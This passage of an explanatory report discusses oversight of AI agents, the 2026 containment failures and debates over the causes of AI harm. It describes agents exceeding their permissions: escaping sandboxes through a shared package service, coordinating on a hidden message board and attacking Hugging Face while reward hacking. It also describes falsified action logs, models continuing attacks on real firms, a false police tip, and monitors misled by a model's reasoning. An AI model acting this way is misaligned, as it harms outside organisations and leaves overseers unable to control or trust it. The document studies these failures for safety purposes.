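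People also miss errors in finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each, using a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed only two.

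The third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with this display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% and 73% respectively, which is not a meaningful difference with so few participants. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

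### Approving every step

Step-by-step approval works best for short tasks with a few serious actions that the reviewer understands, such as paying an invoice, and works badly for long programming tasks, where the prompts are numerous and often unreadable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, such as the bare name of a script; some involved both.

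Those 80 reports do not show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. They are 28% of the total, and Anthropic found full automatic approval in 20% to more than 40% of Claude Code sessions, depending on the user's experience. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different users and products, but it does not suggest that fully auto-approved sessions are greatly overrepresented among the reports.

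Asking about more actions can even reduce safety. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every needless prompt uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. Suppose a filter passes on a share r of the bad actions, and the reviewer catches a share c₁ of those. If the reviewer would catch a share c₂ when asked about everything, filtering catches more whenever

r × c₁ > c₂

If the filter sends 80% of bad actions to the reviewer and the reviewer catches 80% of those, together they catch 64%. Asking the reviewer to approve every action is better only if the reviewer can still catch more than 64% of bad actions despite the extra prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

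### Approving the plan

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens and can catch a misunderstanding before the agent does any work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people and a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, varying how much people took part in planning and in carrying out the plan. Their involvement could fix bad plans and faulty steps, but it also added mental effort and sometimes made a plan worse. It did not help people judge when to trust the result, possibly because flawed plans often looked plausible.

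Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem when people reviewed an agent's finished work. Their second study compared three summaries, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

Neither study shows that approving plans generally beats approving steps, and He and colleagues recommend fitting the user's involvement to the task. Approving a plan makes sense if the main danger is that the agent will pursue the wrong goal and people can undo the steps, as when it reorganises the shop's code inside a sandbox. It is less suitable for a bank transfer, where the plan can be right but the account number wrong.

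### Approving consequences, or stepping in when needed

Basing approval on an action's consequences suits long tasks in which a few actions matter much more than the rest, such as sending a file outside the company after an hour of work on it. The approval prompt has to state what the action will do, given what the agent has already done, so the software must keep a reliable record of where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this and tested it on two small models, without human participants. When it blocked suspicious actions, harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The monitor missed more violations when the attacks adapted to it.

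Stepping in only when needed suits reversible work that a skilled person is watching. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a second. The harness also has to enforce the stop. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent started deleting her emails after she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued when she told it to stop.

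Agents cannot yet reliably decide when they need help. The models tested in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. But the company acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

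Reviewing the consequences of only irreversible actions takes less human work than approving every action. Suppose the shop's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 8 are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample. At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, a reviewer would spend about four and a half hours a day on short prompts for every action, but less than five minutes on full accounts of the consequences of the 8 irreversible ones. This saving depends on identifying those 8 correctly. A filter that missed one in six would let one or two run without review on an average day, so the shop should put known irreversible actions, such as deleting customer records, on a fixed list that always requires approval.

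## The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute broke into real systems or interfered with real organisations. Three of the four cases below involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret piece of data called the flag. The testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have in order to measure the models' full ability, so preventing harm depended mostly on containment.

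| Case | Intended boundary | What happened to it | Time before the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandboxes without internet access | Agents broke through it | 11 days in July, though staff had seen earlier signs in May |
| Anthropic's tests with a partner | A simulated network without internet access | It was open by mistake | Up to three months for three incidents, about seven for a fourth |
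| The AI Security Institute's test | The scope of the exercise, with internet access on | There was no network boundary | Less than five weeks |
| Anthropic's tasks on live websites | Written rules, with internet access on | The rules did not cover ordinary forms | 72 days for a false police tip |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, without internet access or any approved way to contact the other agents. The agents could install software through a shared internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial product, and this service had limited internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out of their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in the service.

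The earliest signs came two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file, and such notes developed into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed activity on the board and agents' forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board.

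A later warning did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents either. According to its technical report, a security alert on 27 June led responders to a test whose agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

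Some agents looked for help with their tasks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used login credentials that anyone could find online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover what the agents had done. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems three days earlier.

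### Why so many agents joined in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with hard tasks may simply have worked longer and so had more time to find the board. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier plans as they put in more effort.

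The evaluation nonprofit METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their method too. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. Both explanations describe reward hacking. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked their method.

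Some agents declined to take part, writing that the attack was clearly unethical, and left the board. A few of them took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, often after noting that it was outside their task. One hesitated, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. The refusals could not contain the group because each one limited only the agent that refused.

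After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the same model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (standing instructions). An experiment of this size would still need a boundary. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise try to break out, a 100-fold cut leaves 10, and one success is enough if the agents can share it.

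OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the run.

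### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the signs from training in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

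OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. The account of how agents behaved that week therefore has independent support, but OpenAI is the source for what is known about the missed warnings.

The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions. Every example the investigators saw was a small trial, apparently aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. Even so, an operator who wants to know whether containment held should keep a log that the contained agents cannot alter.

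### Anthropic's tests on a network left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises the company ran with an outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

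| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
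| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually decided that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The original search of 141,006 runs had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

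The company at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to have believed the prompt. It revised this account in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

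Anthropic now blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It has not found a single root cause in training, but it suspects that flawed tasks contributed, and its experiment with 80 environments containing such tasks suggests the same.

The reruns also weakened the most hopeful part of the July account. Anthropic had cautiously noted that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, which fitted the idea that more advanced models respond better. When researchers reran that model, it usually kept attacking. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better in this simulation, but 30% is far too high for an operator to leave the network open.

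Anthropic still believes none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed network would have prevented the harm whether a model was mistaken, biased or reckless, so the revised account of causes strengthens the case for isolation.

### A test with the internet deliberately on

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

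The institute ran the test in July and published a first report on 4 August, so it noticed the failure much sooner than the companies noticed most of theirs.

The institute had opened the connection on purpose, so checking the network settings would not have prevented this. Preventing it depended on the model keeping to the exercise, or on someone stopping a run that went beyond it. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic now plans to work out with the outside testers whether they can reliably detect and stop such runs.

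The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Testers may therefore underestimate what a model could do, because with internet access it could look things up and download tools as a real attacker would.

### A false tip to the police

The review that Anthropic began in July also uncovered less serious incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, groups them into four kinds. Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, gained access to data protected by a fee or an access token, and evaded limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

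In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. On 18 July, the model submitted a made-up statement that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests.

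The intended boundary was a set of instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything destructive. It had not forbidden submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in rules that list what is forbidden. A rule that let the model read pages but submit nothing without permission would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked harmless searches and quizzes.

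The tip went to the police department's spam folder, and officers never investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and says their real-world impact was minimal. But it responded more broadly, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) notes that in many of these cases the company had given Claude ambiguous or impossible tasks, as OpenAI had in ExploitGym.

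### Pauses, isolation and live monitoring

OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies then changed the conditions under which agents run.

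| Weakness | New rule | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The test network was open by mistake | No internet by default in cybersecurity tests, and a check before each evaluation begins | Anthropic and its partners |
| One flawed service gave access to the internet | A single compromise must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks | OpenAI |
| The prompt described the network wrongly | Prompts give instructions about what is off limits, not claims about the network | Anthropic and its partners |
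| Some tasks had no solution | Testers confirm beforehand that each task is solvable | Anthropic and its partners |
| Staff reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards | A live monitor ends a run that leaves its scope and alerts a person | Anthropic and its partners |
| Staff let a run continue after an alert | After a severe alert, responders pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was false | OpenAI |

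Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, responders would need a reason to let a run continue. In June, they instead looked for a reason to stop the run and decided that they did not have one.

Layered isolation works best if the layers fail independently. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating each of two independent layers, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating both. If both layers depend on the same service, one flaw in that service may let the agent defeat both, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness because the service that supplied software also connected to the internet.

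Live monitoring catches some failures that isolation misses, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic ran its newer reasoning-based monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the results are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle new kinds of failure.

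The new rules have not ended the incidents. In September, OpenAI paused training one of its most advanced models after agents hacked US government websites and flooded a United Nations site with requests, Europa Press reports.

### What separate sandboxes still share

The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, argues that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through anything they share. The clearest example is OpenAI's package service, which was outside every sandbox and which all the agents could use. METR found that agents could leave messages on the July board with only the minimal permissions needed to install software. Applying least privilege to one agent at a time would have left those permissions in place.

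Lampson described the same kind of leak in 1973, but he was concerned with a program that passes a customer's data to an outsider. In OpenAI's case, both the sender and the receiver were inside the containment. Sharing notes let the agents divide the work, reuse one another's discoveries and continue after an individual run ended. METR judges that the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test of one agent in one sandbox would therefore have underestimated the risk.

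The agents also had behaviour in common from their training. OpenAI cleared the board when it rebuilt the service in July, but it kept testing a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. That model's agents then found a new way to exchange notes. OpenAI's analysis shows that unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model, so clearing the service did not remove the agents' learned tendency to communicate.

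An operator can reduce this sharing by giving each agent a separate copy of a service, or by letting agents read from it but not write to it. Separate copies cost more to run, and faint signals such as delays may still pass between programs on the same machine. 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs, too many to check, but the agents may depend on only a handful of shared services, which people can inspect.

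Green's argument is a strong objection to treating a sandbox as complete isolation, but not to using one. A faint signal between two agents does little harm if neither can reach anything valuable. OpenAI's shared service was dangerous because it let agents cooperate and also gave them a way out of the sandbox.

### How often containment succeeds

Case reports cannot show how often containment succeeds, because people write them about failures. A success rate also requires the number of times that an agent seriously tried to get out:

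success rate = 1 − escapes / serious attempts

The number of attempts is hard to establish, since a blocked attempt has no victim and may look like ordinary troubleshooting. Other totals are poor substitutes because they don't measure containment. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500, while the institute found nine among 43, or about one in five, but the searches covered different tasks and models. The institute's test had no network boundary that could have held, so its figure estimates the model's propensity in that exercise. With only 43 runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

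The record of failures also depends on whether companies look for them. Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and a company that never searches its logs will have none to report. Green points out that outside investigators keep finding further traces of agent activity on public websites. More favourably, when Anthropic ran monitors over recent evaluations inside its own sandbox software, it found no case in which a model had broken through to outside resources. It did find faulty settings that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. How strongly this supports the sandbox's security depends on how many of those models tried to get out.

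Deliberate escape tests could supply the missing estimate of how likely a model is to escape when it tries. If a capable model tries to escape 300 times under supervision and never succeeds, then by the 3/p rule, its chance of escaping is below about 1% per attempt, with 95% confidence, provided the attempts are independent and the model makes a real effort. Anthropic now asks its partners to run such tests before an evaluation begins. A result for single agents would not apply to a group like the one at OpenAI, so some tests should let many agents work together.

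## Is capability the main cause of harm? Arguments and incident records

The test incidents of 2026 happened partly because the models were skilled at hacking and partly because they could reach the internet. People who think capability is the main cause of harm from AI have a strong reason to withhold capability, while people who blame access, users or institutions would rather change those. Some of this disagreement exists because people mean different things by "main cause".

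### Three meanings of "main cause"

"Main cause" can mean a necessary condition, something without which the harm would not have happened. The online shop's agent was able to write the command that wiped the customer database, had the password, and issued the command. The database would have survived if any one of these had been missing. Capability, access and propensity were therefore all necessary for this harm, so this meaning rarely singles out one factor.

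A main cause can also be whatever differs most between cases that ended in harm and cases that did not. Fire investigators don't blame a warehouse fire on oxygen, because warehouses that never burn contain it too. The answer then depends on which cases one compares. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says that developers have run tests like the one behind the incident for years and that what has changed is the models' capability. Stephen Casper of Harvard says the test was apparently neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Both can be right, because capability distinguishes the incident from similar tests of older models, and access would distinguish it from a test of the same models on an isolated network.

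Finally, "main cause" may mean the factor that is easiest to change. This is the most useful meaning for choosing a safety measure, but the answer depends on who is choosing. The shop can revoke a password in a minute, but retraining the model is up to its developer, who has little say over which passwords customers give it.

### Harm as a product of four factors

The formula from the start of the report, p × D, gives the expected harm from one task. Splitting p into propensity and capability, using access for D and adding exposure (how often the system works where it could do the harm) gives the expected harm over a year:

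harm = exposure × propensity × capability × access

Suppose the shop is worried that its agent will break into other systems to finish its work. All the figures below are invented.

| Factor | Value | One way to halve it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: tasks a year | 10,000 | Use the agent half as much | $400,000 |
| Propensity: share of tasks with an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | Pay for a better-behaved model | $30,000 |
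| Capability: share of attempts that succeed | 1 in 5 | Switch to a less skilled model | $60,000 |
| Access: damage per success | $50,000 | Move half the data out of reach | $2,000 |

The shop should expect ten attempts, two successes and $100,000 of damage a year. Halving any one of the four factors cuts the damage to $50,000. Cutting any one factor by a share c leaves (1 − c) times the original harm, so nobody can identify a main cause from the product alone.

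Each change would save $50,000, but their costs differ, and only limiting access and buying the better-behaved model are worth their price. Once the shop has limited access, though, only $50,000 of expected harm remains. The better-behaved model would then save $25,000 and cost $30,000, so it would no longer be worth buying.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and similar factors in one universal formula, because different routes to harm work differently. For example, a fraudster who pastes a chatbot's text into an email supplies both the motive and the access. Scoring the chatbot's own access as zero would wrongly give an expected harm of zero. Calculating the product separately for each route and adding the results is more reliable.

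### Power and access instead of intelligence

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to a summary of the essay, they argue that humans owe their power to tools, not to raw intelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, identifies the main disagreement as how capability leads to power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to treat a more capable system as a more powerful one, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think power depends on what people and institutions allow. For example, a system capable of running a bank has no power over it until someone gives the system access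 to the accounts or it takes that access itself.

The 2026 incidents tested this view because agents took access that nobody had given them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, still consider the incidents primarily a security problem. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that further investment in control is likely to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They add that agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, which gives society time to respond.

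They also admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now treat cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. This brings them closer to people who worry about capability, at least on hacking.

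Their case is strong for current agents, since an isolated network would have stopped the break-ins. It is weaker for future agents, and they accept that control will keep pace only if companies invest enough in it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes that control can be enough without alignment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

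### Institutions that give up control step by step

People could also lose control without any AI system breaking out. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and institutions that keep people involved are at a competitive disadvantage. The effects can spread, for example from the economy to government. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to voters than one funded by taxes on wages.

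Each step toward automation may look sensible to whoever takes it. A tax office that automates its audits may catch more fraud, and a court that automates its scheduling may clear its backlog. A sandbox does not prevent harm from the cumulative effect of these steps, because no system exceeds its permissions. Human approval helps only as long as the people who approve can still refuse, which is difficult once the office has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

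Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but set a high standard of proof for calling it permanent. Delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep the right to revise the arrangement and the means to replace the system. People would have to lose meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki define influence as the practical ability to shape goals and challenge decisions, which does not require supervising every action.

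Capability still matters here, since no office would delegate its audits to a system that could not do them. But institutions decide how fast to delegate, and they could lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. The argument is hard to test against incident records because a slow transfer of authority involves no single event that anyone would report.

### Misuse by people and mistakes by weak systems

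AI can do harm while working as intended. A criminal who clones someone's voice to defraud their family does not need a system that is autonomous or badly behaved. The harmful intent comes from the criminal, so improving the system's goals prevents the fraud only if the system learns to refuse.

AI also does harm by working badly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on code changes and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A more capable agent might have followed the instructions, so withholding capability could make such failures more common.

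Incident collections roughly show how often people report each kind of harm. The AI Incident Database gathers reports from the public and experts, and has 988 incidents sorted by cause and type of risk. The last two counts in the table come from subtracting the counts for the listed subcategories from those for their broader categories.

| Classification | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
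| Main cause: the AI system | 699 | 71% |
| Main cause: a person | 281 | 28% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 84 | 9% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 6 | 0.6% |
| Other failures of AI systems, including dangerous capabilities and conflicting goals | 8 | 0.8% |

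Lack of capability or robustness is the largest category of risk, and reports of fraud are far more common than reports of cyberattacks. These counts support both objections as descriptions of the past. But the categories do not include access. If someone gave an agent a password it didn't need, the classification would not show it, so the counts can't show whether access matters more than capability.

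The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents from the same database and reports that about half were intentional. If the 988 incidents are among the 1,600 and their classifications have not changed, about 63% of the rest were intentional. The Initiative also found that the share of incidents due to lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and manipulation rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reports.

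This trend supports the misuse objection, but it also shows that capability matters. Convincing fake video has only recently become cheap to make, although fraud is much older than AI. Since 2022, criminals' motives have probably changed less than the quality of the tools and the number of people who can use them.

### What incident collections miss

Software assigned most of these labels. A language model sorted the 1,600 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has checked samples but not completed a systematic validation, so it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to classify news stories as incidents, hazards (potential harms) or neither. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the monitor probably shares many of its sources with the AI Incident Database, so agreement between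 the two is only weak confirmation of their findings.

A single label can also combine several causes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes Anthropic's test incidents to a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments". The misconfiguration was a human error about access, and Anthropic now also blames recklessness in the models, so someone counting malfunctions would miss both causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

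Incident collections built from news reports can include only what journalists hear about and choose to cover, a limit that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) calls visibility bias. A fake video of a celebrity gets coverage, but a deleted database may go unreported if the company quietly restores it from a backup. Only 22 of the 988 recorded incidents happened during development and testing, before deployment, although the most serious containment failures of 2026 occurred at that stage.

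Kumar and colleagues' registry of 487 public disclosures is more specific to agents and shows that raw shares can be misleading. They examined 336 records in which a generative AI system acted and counted those in which someone suffered a real consequence.

| Type of system | Records with real harm |
|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% |
| Agent that needs approval | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% |

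Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that harm rises steeply with autonomy, as their registry appears to show. The share of cases that did harm at each level of autonomy may mostly reflect how the cases became public. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 real attacks and spontaneous failures did harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. The registry records just two attacks or spontaneous failures among agents that need approval, compared with 33 among fully autonomous agents. It also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running at each level.

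### The school strike in Minab

A cause is hardest to assign when the facts are disputed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the AI-enabled Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

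According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the harm would have happened without AI. Planners using the same outdated intelligence might have chosen the same building without software. If over-reliance did contribute, the problem was that people trusted the system more than its reliability or the quality of its data justified, not that it was too capable.

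The pace is easier to assess. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Several people can review targets at once, and some reviews may have happened days earlier, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But if a system lets an army strike faster, the same error rate produces more wrong strikes per day. The army could reduce that risk without changing the model, by requiring recent evidence for every target or by striking more slowly.

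### Disasters that past records cannot contain

People who consider capability the main cause reply that incident collections leave out the harms they fear most. If ordinary AI incidents cost $1 billion a year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the disaster adds $10 billion a year to expected harm, ten times as much as all the ordinary incidents. But the chance of a decade without such a disaster is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so ten years of records would probably contain no sign of the largest risk.

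This is a good reason not to rank causes by counting past incidents. But it doesn't establish the 1% chance, and a critic could make the disaster negligible by assuming a chance of one in a million. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as capability tests and near misses. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not prove the other steps. For example, an AI system that disrupts the world's banks would still be a long way from causing human extinction, because people are widely spread and can adapt.

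### When capability enlarges access

Another reply is that the four factors are not independent. OpenAI's agents gained internet access that the company had not given them, because they were skilled enough to find flaws in a shared service. In the product, this means that access rises with capability. If access grows in proportion to capability raised to the power k, then

harm ∝ capability^(1 + k)

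When k = 1, halving capability cuts harm to a quarter, while halving exposure or propensity still halves it, so capability now matters more than the other factors.

However, capability can also make harm less likely, because more capable systems make fewer mistakes. If propensity, which here includes mistakes, falls in proportion to capability raised to the power m, the exponent becomes 1 + k − m. The values below are invented.

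| Kind of harm | k | m | Effect of doubling capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into other systems, with weak boundaries | 1 | 0 | Four times the harm |
| Breaking into other systems, with boundaries that hold | 0 | 0 | Twice the harm |
| Accidental damage inside a sandbox | 0 | 2 | Half the harm |

Much of the disagreement over capability can be restated as a disagreement about k and m. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect that good security can keep k near zero. People who expect superintelligent systems think k will grow until no boundary holds. The incidents of 2026 show that k is above zero for some current agents under ordinary precautions, but not how high it would be under careful ones.

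The value of k depends on people's choices as well as on security, because people choose to give capable systems more access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview more autonomy than any earlier model, for example. Training can also change m by making a model behave better or worse at the same level of ability.

### How fast capability is growing

Capability is also changing quickly. METR measures it by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

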